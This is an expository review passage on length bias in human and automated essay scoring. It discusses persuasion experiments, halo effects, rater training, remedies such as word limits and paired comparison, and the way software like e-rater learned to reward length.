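| Most | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

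Extra length moved the students who knew least by 1.5 points and had almost no effect on the others. Strong arguments were significantly more persuasive than weak ones only for the students who knew most. However, tests of whether the effect of length depended on knowledge were not statistically significant, so the contrast between the groups is suggestive at best.

This is only partly reassuring about essay readers, who are mostly teachers and know a lot about writing, because a grader can give an essay a high mark without agreeing with it. Two other ratings in the experiment are closer to grading. Students rated the reasoning in long messages about half a point higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rated the writers of long messages about 0.9 points more expert, which was on the border of significance. This gap in perceived expertise was largest, at 2.2 points,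 among the students who knew most, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. Since an essay mark is partly a judgment of the writer's ability, length might influence expert readers even when it doesn't persuade them.

Catapano, working with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala, found a similar effect on apparent expertise. In one of their experiments, 369 people saw a social media post that recommended a brand of iced coffee for either three reasons or nine. Nine reasons made the author seem more expert but also more biased. The two impressions largely cancelled out, so people liked the brand only slightly more and were no more interested in trying it. An essay reader has less reason to suspect bias, because the test told the student to argue for a position. Length might therefore help a student more than it helps an advertiser, but none of these experiments involved grading.

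### A shortcut can be accurate and unfair

Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn this shortcut from experience. If most of the strong arguments they come across are long and detailed, they start to treat length as a sign of strength. On a timed essay test, where longer essays usually are better, the shortcut can make an uncertain reader more accurate.

Suppose that quality and length correlate at .6, and that a reader's impression of an essay is its true quality plus a random error. Let *v* be the variance of the error divided by the variance of quality. If two essays make the same impression on the reader but differ in length by one standard deviation, the best guess is that the longer one is better by

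.6*v* / (.64 + *v*)

standard deviations of quality. When the errors vary as much as quality does, *v* is 1 and the result is 0.37. If more careful reading cuts *v* to a quarter, the result falls to 0.17. With no errors it is zero, because the reader then knows how good each essay is and length adds nothing.

A reader who is unsure can therefore make smaller errors on average by giving some credit for length. This is still a length bias, because it underrates good short essays and overrates padded ones. The calculation also suggests that the bias will be larger when readers are hurried or the rubric is vague, since both make their impressions less reliable. It doesn't show that readers make this adjustment, or that they make it in the right amount.

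### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when one quality of a text influences a reader's marks for another. Experiments have shown this clearly for spelling and grammar. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), who altered two graduate-level texts. One had good grammar and spelling but did not cover the required content, and the other covered the content but was full of errors. Raters gave the first text higher marks for content, even when they used a rubric. In a 2021 experiment by Jansen and colleagues, better spelling raised the marks for five other qualities, including how well an essay supported its arguments.

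Changing one feature of a few texts isolates its effect but doesn't show much about how teachers grade ordinary schoolwork. Trüb and colleagues instead used 35 unaltered stories that sixth-graders had written in English as a foreign language. Two hundred trainee teachers each marked four of the stories on nine qualities, and the researchers compared their marks with those of intensively trained experts. Spelling and vocabulary were the main sources of halo effects, and punctuation contributed less. The trainees' marks for grammar depended more on these other qualities than on the grammar itself.

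*Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* (Lohmann, Lötscher and colleagues, 2025) analysed 6,300 judgments that 315 German and Swiss trainee teachers made of older students' argumentative essays. Good language raised the marks for structure and content, and good content raised the marks for language and structure. Both effects were much smaller than the link between a feature's mark and its actual quality. The trainees also marked an essay lower when the other essays they were reading were better.

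Trüb and colleagues did not include length among the nine features they studied, and they did not find the closest feature, level of detail, to be a main source of halo effects. But length could work indirectly. If a longer essay gets a higher content mark, deserved or not, that mark may then raise the others, as content marks did in the study by Lohmann and colleagues. The padding trial fits this idea, since the rating for coverage rose most. The study of primary-school writing does not fit it, since length was strongly related to content marks but hardly at all to marks for grammar and spelling. Perhaps those errors are so easy to see that graders notice them even when the content has impressed them.

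A holistic score makes any halo effect harder to detect, because the reader never records the separate judgments. Studies that compare trainees with experts also miss any halo effect that the experts share. The experiments that altered the texts avoid this problem, and they found halo effects too.

### Training readers to agree

Testing programmes judge raters mainly by how well they agree with each other, so length is a useful cue. Raters will seldom disagree about which of two essays is longer, even though they may disagree about whether an example is convincing.

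A small model shows what happens when two raters share a preference for length. Suppose each rater's mark is the essay's true quality plus an error that varies as much as quality does, and the two raters' errors are unrelated. Now suppose both raters also add a bonus of half a standard deviation of quality for each standard deviation of length.

| Raters' behaviour | Correlation between two raters | Correlation of one rater's marks with true quality |
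|---|---|---|
| No bonus for length | .50 | .71 |
| Bonus, when length is unrelated to quality | .56 | .67 |
| Bonus, when length and quality correlate at .6 | .65 | .77 |

The length bonus makes marks less accurate when length has nothing to do with quality, and more accurate when the two are closely related. It increases agreement in both cases, so a programme that looks only at agreement can't tell which is happening and has no reason to discourage the bonus.

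The TOEFL essays allow a rough check of Perelman's claim that much of the agreement between readers comes from length. Length correlated with the average of the two raters' marks at about .6, which implies about .55 for a single rater. If the raters' marks had nothing in common except their link with length, they would correlate at .55 × .55, or about .30. The actual correlation was .67, so length can account statistically for a little under half of the agreement, and some of that is fair if longer essays are better. Among essays of the same length, the two raters' marks would still correlate at about .53, which means they were responding to a good deal besides length.

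Training could unintentionally strengthen the link between length and marks. The best of the SAT's anchor papers were nearly always the longest. If the experts' marks on a calibration test also favour long essays, a rater who has picked up the pattern will pass more easily. Fleckenstein and colleagues say that the professional raters in their study were extensively trained to mark five-paragraph essays, and that this training included "a keen appreciation of text length" as a criterion of quality. They suggest this explains why the professionals gave more credit for length than the trainee teachers did, but they did not measure what the training had taught.

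The two groups also differed in what they were used to reading. German students usually get closer to 90 minutes to write an argumentative essay in an exam, so the trainees may not have realised how hard it is to write a long one in 30. Professional raters of timed tests have more reason to treat length as a sign of fluency than teachers whose students have plenty of time.

Comparing new and experienced raters who do the same job is a better test. In the two studies that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite, the link between length and marks was slightly stronger among experienced raters, which is evidence against the idea that readers lose the preference with experience. But experienced raters may just make fewer random errors, which would strengthen the link even if experience didn't make them give more credit for length. Suppose that nobody gives any credit for length and that quality correlates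 with length at .6. If new raters' marks correlate with quality at .7, they will correlate with length at .7 × .6 = .42. If experienced raters' marks correlate with quality at .8, they will correlate with length at .48. To show that training creates a bias, researchers would need to test the same raters before and after training, using essays whose quality they know from another source.

Experience may not make raters more accurate. Among the trainees Lohmann and colleagues studied, those who reported more experience of assessing texts tended to judge less accurately. They were all still students, so this may not hold for people who have scored essays for years.

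### Two or three minutes per essay

SAT readers had two to three minutes to read and judge each essay. At 240 words a minute, the average SAT essay of 290 words takes about 73 seconds to read. An essay of 435 words, the length that the trend in the College Board's data suggests for a perfect 12, takes about 109 seconds. At that speed, a reader who keeps to two minutes has only about ten seconds left to judge the long essay, compared with nearly 50 for the average one. Most people would read handwriting more slowly, which would leave even less time for judging.

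Petty and Cacioppo's theory suggests that this matters, since people who lack the opportunity to examine arguments should rely more on simple cues. The calculation about uncertain readers supports the same conclusion. But SAT readers were also professionals doing a supervised job, with more motivation to be careful than a student who reads an editorial for course credit. The theory alone can't predict which influence is stronger.

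Lohmann and colleagues found that trainees judged essays more accurately when they spent longer on them and when they switched back and forth between essays to keep their marks consistent. SAT readers, who read each essay once and moved on, could do neither. But the trainee result is a correlation, and more conscientious or able people may both take longer and judge better. Greater overall accuracy also doesn't show that the slower trainees were less influenced by length. A direct test would randomly give some raters two minutes per essay and others ten, and compare how much credit each group gave for padding.

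Haste is probably not the whole explanation. The judges in the padding trial each had only one review to rate, so they weren't under the pressure of an SAT reader with a stack of essays to finish, but padding still raised their ratings.

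## What remedies did test designers try, and did they work?

Hurried or uncertain readers may use length as a shortcut, and their training may teach them to. Testing programmes have tried training readers differently, changing how readers record their marks, and setting different tasks. They usually made these changes for reasons other than length, so much of the evidence about the effect on length bias is indirect.

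### Teaching raters about a bias

The clearest success concerns handwriting. In their second study, Russell and Tao typed up 60 handwritten compositions by Massachusetts eighth-graders, keeping the errors. Twelve raters, eleven of them teachers, trained for three hours with the state's materials. Eight of the raters then marked the essays without knowing that typed work tends to score lower.

The other four had an extra session first. They learned about the earlier research and compared how long the same essay looked in each format and how visible its mistakes were. They also marked four essays in both formats and discussed why their marks differed. The researchers advised them to keep a mental count of errors as they read, and to think about what was influencing them before they gave a mark. These are the average totals, on a scale from 4 to 20:

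| Raters | Handwritten | Typed | Advantage of handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with standard training | 15.30 | 14.02 | 1.28 |
| Four with the extra session | 15.07 | 15.22 | −0.15 |

Nearly all of the change came from higher marks for typed essays. The extra session didn't make raters noticeably less consistent. Two raters who had the session gave totals within a point of each other on more than 80% of essays, slightly more often than the other raters did.

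Only four raters took part, though, and they knew what the researchers were looking for. They could have closed the gap by adding a little to every typed essay's score instead of reading more fairly. The margin of error is also about 0.9 points, so a small advantage for handwriting may remain. The benefit of the extra session was not statistically significant for the topic development mark alone.

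The font that imitated handwriting also removed the penalty for typing, but four of the eight raters complained that it was very hard to read, and one wrote that the best she could do was "scan for predictable features". If the font makes raters skim, it could easily make them rely more on length.

A much simpler remedy, a one-sentence warning, also had some effect. In a follow-up to the spelling experiment by Jansen and colleagues, 66 trainee teachers each marked four essays, which had either one or seven spelling and punctuation errors per 100 words. Before they started, 30 of them read a sentence saying that spelling strongly influences teachers' judgments of texts. The other 36 read only a request to be balanced and fair. The warning reduced the influence of spelling on the marks for supporting arguments, vocabulary and completing the task, but did not eliminate it. It made no significant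 difference to the marks for grammar, the introduction and conclusion, or the organisation of paragraphs.

Neither experiment tested word count. Russell and Tao changed only how the essays looked, including how long they looked, and Jansen and colleagues deliberately used essays of almost the same length, 450 to 465 words. Both teams could aim to remove the whole effect they studied, because the same words deserve the same mark in any format and spelling should not affect the mark for an argument. Raters shouldn't try to remove the whole effect of word count, because some of the credit that long essays receive is fair. If a trainer only warns raters that long essays tend to get higher marks, the raters may start to mark down essays that are long for good reasons.

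A closer equivalent of Russell and Tao's training would have raters mark an essay and a padded version of it, then discuss any difference between the marks. That would teach them to discount empty words but not to distrust long essays in general. The padded conference reviews from the NeurIPS trial show that such pairs can be written, although the writer has to take care not to improve the text by accident.

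### Does ordinary rubric training help?

Most programmes train raters to apply a rubric without singling out length. A small study presented at the International Writing Across the Curriculum Conference (2012) compared teachers who had this training with teachers who didn't. Forty-two high-school students in Ohio each wrote an essay in 25 minutes, as on the SAT, and 20 English teachers marked all 42 essays.

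| Teachers | Correlation of length and score, with training | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| High school | .60 | .71 |
| College | .62 | .64 |

The presenter concluded that training reduces the influence of length, but the difference among college teachers is negligible. The sample of 42 essays is also too small for precise estimates, since a measured correlation of .60 is compatible with a true value from about .36 to .76. The trained teachers were also stricter, giving an average of 16 points out of 40 compared with 22 for the others, so training changed more than their attention to length.

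Even if the whole difference is real, length still accounted for more than a third of the variation in the trained teachers' scores. This is close to the 39% in the College Board's data, where all the readers had been trained. Rubric training may stop some teachers from rewarding length excessively, but it doesn't remove the link between length and scores.

### Sample essays that break the pattern

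If long anchor papers lead raters to expect a top essay to be long, the obvious remedy is to include short and long samples at each score. If every score had one 200-word sample and one 400-word sample, length and score would be unrelated, and raters would have to look for some other difference between a 3 and a 5.

In 2005 the College Board took a step toward a remedy when it promised Winerip that it would release samples of good short essays. On the trend that Kobrin and colleagues found, 200-word essays would average about 5.9 points out of 12. If scores follow a bell curve around that trend, about one in 200 of these essays would score 10 or more, and a national test produces enough essays to include plenty of them.

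The Board did later publish 20 top-scoring essays, but this kept the promise only if some of them were short. PrepScholar also checked the samples in the Board's scoring guide, all written on the same prompt, to see whether anything had changed since 2005. It found that scores still rose with word count, the pattern Perelman had complained about. These samples were for the public, and the Board may have used a more varied set to train its readers.

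Varied samples may help. The anchor papers in Russell and Tao's study were all handwritten, and one rater who noticed she was applying different standards to typed essays said that samples in both formats would have helped. But short essays with high scores are uncommon on a timed test, and a training set full of them might lead raters to expect too many and mark short essays too generously. A programme could check for this by comparing raters' marks for short and long essays before and after training. It could also include padded versions to test whether raters had become better at ignoring empty words.

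### Separate marks for separate qualities

Analytic scoring could limit the influence of length by making raters judge grammar, vocabulary and organisation separately from how much a student has to say. Lee and colleagues tested six analytic marks on TOEFL essays, with 465 essays on whether history and literature matter more than science and mathematics, and another 465 on children who spend a lot of time practising sports. The table shows how strongly each mark correlated with word count.

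| Mark | History or science | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | .89 | .90 |
| Development | .88 | .88 |
| Vocabulary | .84 | .82 |
| Organisation | .80 | .80 |
| Sentence variety | .79 | .80 |
| Grammar and usage | .75 | .74 |
| Mechanics | .60 | .67 |

These correlations are much higher than the usual .50 to .70, probably in part because the researchers chose many essays from every score level. Very weak and very strong essays were therefore more common than on an ordinary test day. The standard deviation of length was about half the average, compared with 28% on the SAT.

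The marks were also closely related to each other, with correlations from .66 to .89. To see how much of this reflected length, Lee and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which estimate how closely two marks would be related among essays of the same length. If *r* is the correlation between two marks, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with length, the basic formula is

(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

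On the first topic, development and organisation correlated at .84, and their correlations with length were .88 and .80. Controlling for length lowers the correlation between them to .48. Lee and colleagues also allowed for a nonlinear effect of length, which lowered it further to .39. Across all pairs of marks and both topics, the partial correlations ranged from .15 to .69. The highest was between sentence variety and grammar, which both concern control of the language.

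The marks overlapped largely because long essays scored well on all of them. This doesn't prove length misled the raters, because holding length constant also removes any real difference in ability between students who write more and students who write less.

Combining the six marks with equal weight would hardly make the final score less dependent on length. The published correlations imply that the combined score would correlate with length at about .86 on the first topic and .87 on the second, compared with .89 and .90 for the holistic score. A programme could weaken the link by giving more weight to mechanics, but the score would then reward correct punctuation more and ideas less.

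Separate marks do make some trade-offs visible. Lee and colleagues picked out the 61 essays on the first topic whose six marks were unusually uneven. One group of 14 long essays, averaging 371 words, scored high on development (an average of 5.3 out of 6) but low on mechanics (2.6 out of 5). Their holistic scores averaged 5.2 out of 6. A group of 18 short essays, averaging 131 words, had better mechanics (3.9) but weak development (2.9), and their holistic scores averaged only 2.8. A student who sees the separate marks can tell what to work on, and an admissions officer can decide which quality matters more.

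But only 11% to 13% of the essays had such uneven marks, and the method takes a lot of work. The researchers ran two full-day training sessions, one for development and organisation and the other for the remaining four marks. Two raters then had to give each essay a total of 12 marks instead of two. For most students, the six kinds of marks would be nearly the same.

### More time to write

If Perelman is right that length matters much less when students have an hour instead of 25 minutes, giving them more time is a simple remedy. In the GRE study by Powers and Fowles, writing for 60 minutes instead of 40 raised scores by an average of 0.9 points on a scale from 2 to 12, or 0.43 standard deviations. Powers and Fowles did not report word counts, so their study can't show directly whether length mattered less.

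Test designers checked whether extra time made the scores a better guide to writing ability. Students' grades in courses that required writing correlated at .30 with their scores on the 40-minute essays and at .32 with their scores on the 60-minute essays. Students' ratings of their own writing relative to their classmates' correlated at .44 and .39, respectively. None of the ten such comparisons between the two time limits showed a significant difference.

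If the shorter limit had caused length to distort the scores badly, the longer limit should have improved these correlations. But a modest improvement would have been almost impossible to detect. In the earlier model of two raters, removing an unjustified bonus for length raised the correlation between one rater's marks and true quality from .67 to .71. The same proportional gain would raise a correlation of .30 to about .32, a difference well within the margin of error for 300 students.

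Powers and Fowles also tried giving students more time to think by showing them a topic before the test. Each student received one of the two topics in advance and saw the other for the first time on the day. Seeing the topic early made no significant difference to scores. This weakens the idea that students write short, weak essays mainly because they have never thought about the topic, although some students may not have prepared.

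Longer time limits also make tests longer, and critics said the SAT was already too long in 2005, when it took nearly four hours. In the GRE study, 75% of students said they had enough time with a 40-minute limit, compared with 88% with a 60-minute limit.

### Limits on length

A maximum word count reduces the influence of length even if readers remain as biased as before. Suppose a reader gives half a point too much for every extra 100 words. If the standard deviation of essay length is 80 words, this bias typically moves a student's mark by 0.4 points. If a word limit reduces the standard deviation to 20 words, the typical error falls to 0.1 points.

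The weak link in Norton's psychology coursework, which had a word limit, may be partly a result of this.

Lee and colleagues suggested that controlling essay length might also make separate marks more distinct and therefore more useful. But a limit changes what the test measures. Students have to select and compress their ideas, which is a useful skill in most professions but not the same as fluency. A language test may be partly meant to measure whether students can write a lot of correct English quickly. A limit also helps only if nearly everyone can reach it. If the limit is 400 words and weaker students run out of time at 150, length will still vary a great deal.

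Setting a minimum length can strengthen the link between length and marks. Lee and colleagues told their raters to give any essay of fewer than about 90 words the lowest mark on all six qualities, because such a short text often gave them too little to judge. If essay lengths followed a bell curve, this rule applied to roughly one essay in eight. The researchers acknowledged that the rule may have increased the correlations between the marks and length.

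The rule is a reasonable way to handle missing evidence, because a student who writes two correct sentences hasn't shown that they can organise an argument. But it makes length an explicit criterion at the bottom of the scale, and it treats an 85-word answer with perfect spelling the same as one full of mistakes. A programme that uses such a rule should exclude the essays it applies to when studying length bias. Otherwise, it may mistake the effect of its own instructions for the raters' preference.

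### Shorter and more constrained tasks

Several short tasks could replace one open-ended essay. In *Validating a Writing Test for Graduate Admissions* (Powers, Fowles and Boyles, 1996), about 470 people who had taken the GRE tried different combinations of essays and 20-minute exercises. In one exercise, they had to explain a statement, give their own position and support it with an example, all in a single paragraph. In another, they had to explain a quotation. In a third, they had to revise a badly written passage of 350 to 400 words without adding or removing any ideas.

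The revision exercise is the most interesting remedy for length bias. Everyone starts with the same content, so students can't get a higher mark by adding another example, and unnecessary words are a fault they have to correct. The exercise resembles the experiment researchers need to run on readers, except that here students have to improve the wording while the ideas stay fixed.

The researchers wanted to find out which tasks best reflected writing ability, not to reduce the influence of length. They compared scores with grades, students' assessments of their own writing, writing accomplishments such as published articles, and samples of coursework. The traditional essay came out best and the revision exercise had some potential, but the other two seemed harder to defend. The quotation exercise gave readers so little to judge that they felt able to use only a three-point scale. Constraining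 a task can therefore remove useful differences between students along with differences in length.

Another option is to set several full essays, as the College Board does in its Advanced Placement exams, which high-school students take for college credit. This makes marks depend less on luck with the topic. But students who write a lot on one topic probably write a lot on others, so averaging their marks wouldn't remove the effect of graders preferring longer essays, and neither does adding a second reader.

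The SAT combined its essay with multiple-choice questions. "The multiple-choice makes the writing test valid," the College Board's vice president for research told Winerip. Word count did matter less for the combined score than for the essay score, because the essay was only part of the combined score. The change didn't affect how readers judged the essay.

### The SAT's second essay

The College Board announced a redesign of the SAT in 2014 and introduced the new essay in March 2016. According to *Validity of SAT® Essay Scores for Predicting First-Year Grades* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019), students read a published argument of 650 to 750 words and had 50 minutes to explain how its author tried to persuade readers, without saying whether they agreed. Two graders each gave the essay separate marks from 1 to 4 for reading, analysis and writing, and the Board reported the sum of their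 marks for each skill, from 2 to 8. The essay became optional, and its scores no longer counted towards the main SAT total.

This combined several possible remedies for length bias, including twice as much time, separate marks and a shared source text. Students given a text don't have to think of their own examples, which could make essays differ less in length. Readers can also check whether a claim about the text is right, so invented facts are less useful as filler. But students could still pad their essays by summarising or quoting long parts of the text without adding analysis, much as the NeurIPS researchers padded reviews with material from the papers' own abstracts.

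Length was not among the reasons reported for the redesign. The College Board's president said admissions officers were divided over the essay's value, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAT college-entrance exam’s essay portion to become optional in 2016* (2014). An official at the University of California, which had pushed for the original essay, said it had "a place, but a limited place". PBS's *College Board redesigns the SAT* reported that the Board wanted the test to reflect what students learn in school and to show them using evidence as they would need to in college. Inside Higher Ed noted that the old format had frustrated writing experts because students could ignore the facts, and expected the new one to be less vulnerable to silly answers.

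Marini and colleagues add that students no longer had to spend time forming an opinion on a topic they might hardly have thought about. This matches part of Perelman's explanation for the influence of length, but Marini and colleagues present it as a benefit to students, not as a correction of a bias.

They also tested how well the new scores predicted college grades, using data on more than 180,000 students at 171 institutions. Students with higher essay scores tended to get higher grades in English and writing courses, and the essay scores improved on predictions made from the SAT's reading and writing score alone. The Board could reasonably count this as a success, but it doesn't show whether length mattered less than before. A score that rewards length can still predict grades if students who write more also do better in college.

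In January 2021, the College Board announced that it would stop offering the SAT essay after June, except in some schools that gave the test during the school day. PrepScholar's account of the decision doesn't mention length, but it does say that most colleges had already made the essay optional. Low demand is therefore a more likely explanation than the dispute about word counts, which was already 16 years old.

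### Comparing essays in pairs

In comparative judgment, a judge reads two essays and decides which is better, without giving either a score. After many judges have compared many pairs, a statistical model places all the essays on one scale. A common version of this model uses the gap between two essays on the scale to calculate the chance that a judge prefers one to the other. Reward models for chatbots use the same formula.

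The method handles some problems of ordinary marking well. It doesn't matter if one judge is stricter than another, because nobody has to decide whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4. Judges also don't need to remember a standard from one day to the next.

Collecting more comparisons does not correct a preference for length that judges share. Suppose judges treat the longer essay in a pair as if it were 0.5 units better than it is. They will then choose the longer of two equally good essays about 62% of the time, and the model will place it 0.5 units higher. With ten times as many comparisons, the model's estimate would be more precise but still wrong by 0.5 units.

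A programme can't avoid the problem by comparing only essays of similar length. If judges never compare short essays with long ones, the model can't show which group is better. Linking the groups through a series of small length differences doesn't help. If the 0.5-unit bonus applies to a difference of 200 words and grows steadily with length, each 20-word difference adds 0.05 units, and the ten steps from a 200-word essay to a 400-word one add up to the same 0.5 units.

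Comparing essays could still change how strongly judges prefer longer ones. Seeing two essays side by side makes a difference in length easier to notice, which might encourage judges to use it, but it also makes repetition in the longer essay easier to notice. The evidence on which effect is stronger is indirect. Among the German and Swiss trainees studied by Lohmann and colleagues, those who switched back and forth between essays judged more accurately, which suggests that comparison can help. None of the NeurIPS judges saw an original review next to its padded version. If they had, their preference for padding might have been smaller.

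Comparing essays in pairs also takes more reading than marking them individually. A set of 100 essays has 4,950 possible pairs, although a programme needs only a fraction of them. If each essay appears in 20 comparisons, judges make 1,000 choices and read 2,000 essays, counting repeats. Having two raters mark each essay once takes 200 readings.

### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Evidence | Verdict |
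|---|---|---|
| Teach raters about a specific bias | Four raters stopped marking typed essays lower, and a one-sentence warning reduced the influence of spelling on three of six marks | Works for appearance and partly for spelling, and promising for padding |
| Ordinary rubric training | Correlation with length of .60 instead of .71 for high-school teachers, but .62 instead of .64 for college teachers | At best a small improvement |
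| Anchor papers of varied length | One later set of public SAT samples still showed longer essays scoring higher | Cheap and sensible, but its effect is unknown |
| Separate marks | Six marks combined would correlate with length at about .86, compared with .89 for one holistic score | Useful feedback, but almost no reduction |
| More time | 20 extra minutes raised GRE scores without making them a better guide to writing ability | Unproven for length |
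| Maximum length | Correlation of about .13 in coursework with a 1,250-word limit | Contains the effect of a bias without curing it |
| Minimum length | Lowest marks for TOEFL essays under about 90 words | Strengthens the link |
| Short, constrained tasks | The revision exercise had some potential, but two others were hard to defend | Can fix the content, but may measure less |
| Less weight on the essay | Variance shared with length fell from 39% to about 18% on the SAT | Reduces the effect on the total, not on the essay mark |
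| Source text, as in the 2016 SAT essay | Scores helped predict college grades | May help, but the grades don't test it |
| Comparison in pairs | Indirect evidence that comparing essays improves accuracy | Removes differences in strictness, but not a shared preference for length |

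## What did scoring machines learn from human scores?

Developers usually design scoring software to reproduce the marks that human readers gave. If those readers gave too much credit for length, software that imitates them well will do the same, even though computers don't get tired or rush. Software is therefore not necessarily a better remedy for length bias than retraining readers.

### Countable stand-ins for quality

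Automated scoring began at the University of Connecticut with Project Essay Grade, which started in December 1964 and produced its first results in 1966. Its leader, Ellis Page, distinguished two kinds of variable in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. "Trins" are the intrinsic qualities a reader cares about, such as apt choice of words. "Proxes" are computer measurements that approximate them. For example, the computer couldn't tell whether a word was apt, but it could check whether the word was on a list of common ones.

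At least four teachers marked each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes in each essay. Page then used multiple regression, which finds the weights that bring a formula like this one as close as possible to the teachers' marks:

predicted mark = *w*₀ + *w*₁ × words + *w*₂ × commas + *w*₃ × spelling errors + …

To mark a new essay, the program measures the same features and applies the weights.

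The predictions correlated with the teachers' marks at .71. In a stricter test, the program marked 138 essays that had not been used to set the weights. The correlations between pairs of judges (four teachers and the computer) ranged from .44 to .61, and Page considered the five judges indistinguishable.

Essay length had the largest weight of the 30 features. With the other features held constant, an essay one standard deviation longer got a mark 0.32 standard deviations higher. But on its own, length correlated with the marks at only .32, compared with .51 for average word length.

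The same 30 features predicted teachers' marks for creativity (.71) about as well as their marks for ideas (.72), although none of the features measures originality. Critics had expected the computer to fail at judging creativity. The more creative students may also have used longer words and made fewer mistakes, or fluent writing may have had a halo effect on the marks for creativity, but the computer's success doesn't show which explanation is right.

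Page concluded that the program had already reached its goal if the ratings of expert teachers were "an acceptable goal". Any fault the teachers shared was therefore part of what the program was built to reproduce. A 1995 Education Week report on a revived version of the project used length as its example of a prox.

### How length got into e-rater

ETS has used its own scoring program, e-rater, since 1999. Its developers knew that length predicted human scores, but they left out all direct measures of length because the scoring guides didn't list it as a criterion, as Burstein and Chodorow explain in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*. The program measured about 52 features of grammar, vocabulary and argument. For each topic, a regression on 270 essays then selected the features, usually 8 to 12, that best predicted the readers' scores.

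Some of these features still grew with length. Two of the five features that the regressions selected most often were raw counts. One counted words such as "would" and "might", and the other counted terms that develop an argument, such as "for example" and "because". A 600-word essay will have about twice as many of these as a 300-word essay in the same style.

Another common feature rated the vocabulary of each argument in an essay separately and then combined the ratings. If an essay makes *n* arguments with an average rating of *s*, the combined rating is

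*n*(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

When every argument is rated 4, the unrounded score is 3.3 for an essay with two arguments, 4.0 for one with four, and 4.5 for one with nine. A fair reader might also prefer the essay with more arguments, but more arguments take more words.

*Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004) examined e-rater, a scoring program, on TOEFL essays. Scores from an early version, e-rater99, explained little of the variation in human scores beyond what length explained. A later version, e-rater01, relied more on topical content and varied vocabulary, which made it more accurate and less dependent on length. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, the study also found that human raters responded to qualities of writing that the software missed, so the raters were not just rewarding length.

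The usual checks of agreement with human readers had not revealed the problem. E-rater came within a point of a human reader's score about 92% of the time, as often as a second reader did. Its scores correlated with a reader's at .73, compared with .75 between two readers. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because Burstein and Chodorow calculated that giving every essay a 4 would come within a point 83% or 84% of the time.

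### Why agreement can't reveal a shared bias

ETS researchers later made this criticism themselves. Attali and Burstein (2006) point out in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that software considering only length can agree with human readers almost as well as the readers agree with each other. They write, "Clearly, such a system is not valid."

The earlier model, in which two raters both add a bonus for length, shows how this can happen. We can compare three imaginary machines with the second rater, using the version where length and quality correlate at .6.

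| Source of the second mark | Correlation with one rater's marks | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Another human rater | .65 | .77 |
| Machine that only counts words | .65 | .60 |
| Machine that measures quality perfectly and ignores length | .77 | 1.00 |
| Machine that measures quality perfectly but adds the raters' length bonus | .81 | .96 |

The word counter's scores match a rater's as closely as another rater's do. The machine that copies the raters' bias agrees with them more than the machine that scores every essay correctly does, so a developer who picks the software with the highest agreement will pick the biased machine. Averaging many raters' marks makes this worse, because the biased machine would agree with the average almost perfectly. The same problem can arise with reward models for chatbots.

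Attali and Burstein recommended comparing scores with other evidence, including scores on a different essay by the same student. Among almost 2,000 students in grades 6 to 12 who wrote two essays, e-rater's scores on the two essays correlated at .59, and the average of two human readers' scores correlated at .58. This shows that e-rater is consistent, but length is fairly consistent too. In Page's data, the word counts of two essays by the same student, written about a month apart, correlated at .55.

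### Repairs to e-rater

The version that Attali and Burstein describe replaced more than 60 features with ten, and its designers tried to make the new ones relatively independent of length. For example, it divided the number of grammar errors by the number of words. Experts could also set the weights, which stops a regression from giving a large weight to whatever happens to predict the marks on one topic. A single fixed set of weights produced scores that agreed with human readers' scores about as well as those from the statistically best weights.

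Length still affected the error rates slightly. For technical reasons, the program added one to every error count before dividing by the word count, so an error-free 100-word essay had a rate of 1 in 100 and an error-free 400-word essay had a rate of 1 in 400. That may be fair, because 400 correct words are better evidence of good grammar than 100.

An attempt to trick the software led to other repairs. In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), writing experts wrote essays designed to score higher or lower than they deserved. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) report in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* that 26 of the 30 attempts to score too high succeeded, compared with 10 of the 24 attempts to score too low. Two particularly effective tricks were repeating the same set of paragraphs several times and repeating a single paragraph with a slightly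 different first sentence.

ETS responded by flagging essays with this kind of repetition and sending them to human raters. This is a narrow remedy, though, because a student can also fill space by making the same point in new words.

ETS also limited e-rater's role in the GRE. A human reader scores each essay, and e-rater's score serves only as a check. If the two scores differ, a second person reads the essay, and the final score comes only from human readers. This protects students from errors specific to the software, but less from a preference that the software and the readers share. Nobody rereads a long essay that both overrate, while a deserved high score for a short essay is more likely to differ from e-rater's and trigger another reading.

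ETS had good reason to be cautious. E-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. There was no such gap for Taiwan or other Asian countries. Researchers studying such gaps concluded that e-rater was too lenient about language errors, sometimes undervalued content, and tended to overvalue long essays. So the software gave even more credit for length than the readers it was meant to imitate. The memorised stock sentences that GRE raters had learned to look past may also explain part of the gap for China.

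### Was "development" still length?

Perelman objected that the redesigned e-rater still measured length under other names. The program divides an essay into parts such as a thesis, main points, supporting ideas and a conclusion. Its "organisation" feature depends on how many of the expected parts are present, and its "development" feature is the average length of a part. These two features generally had the largest weights in Attali and Burstein's scoring formulas.

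An essay's word count is the number of its parts multiplied by their average length in words. Neither feature is itself a word count, but a formula that rewards both will usually reward longer essays. Perelman cites a 2008 study by two ETS researchers, Attali and Powers, who found the two features so closely related to word count that they could use word count in place of both.

The one safeguard was that the organisation feature gave no credit for more than three main points, so a student couldn't keep raising the score by adding paragraphs. But lengthening the existing paragraphs would still raise the development score, whether the extra sentences supported the argument or repeated it.

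Perelman also argues that the software can only count and doesn't understand meaning. He says its agreement with human readers depends largely on short time limits, which make length a strong predictor of scores. The finding that e-rater scored long essays higher than trained readers did supports his objection more directly than the strong correlation with word count does.

### ETS's reply

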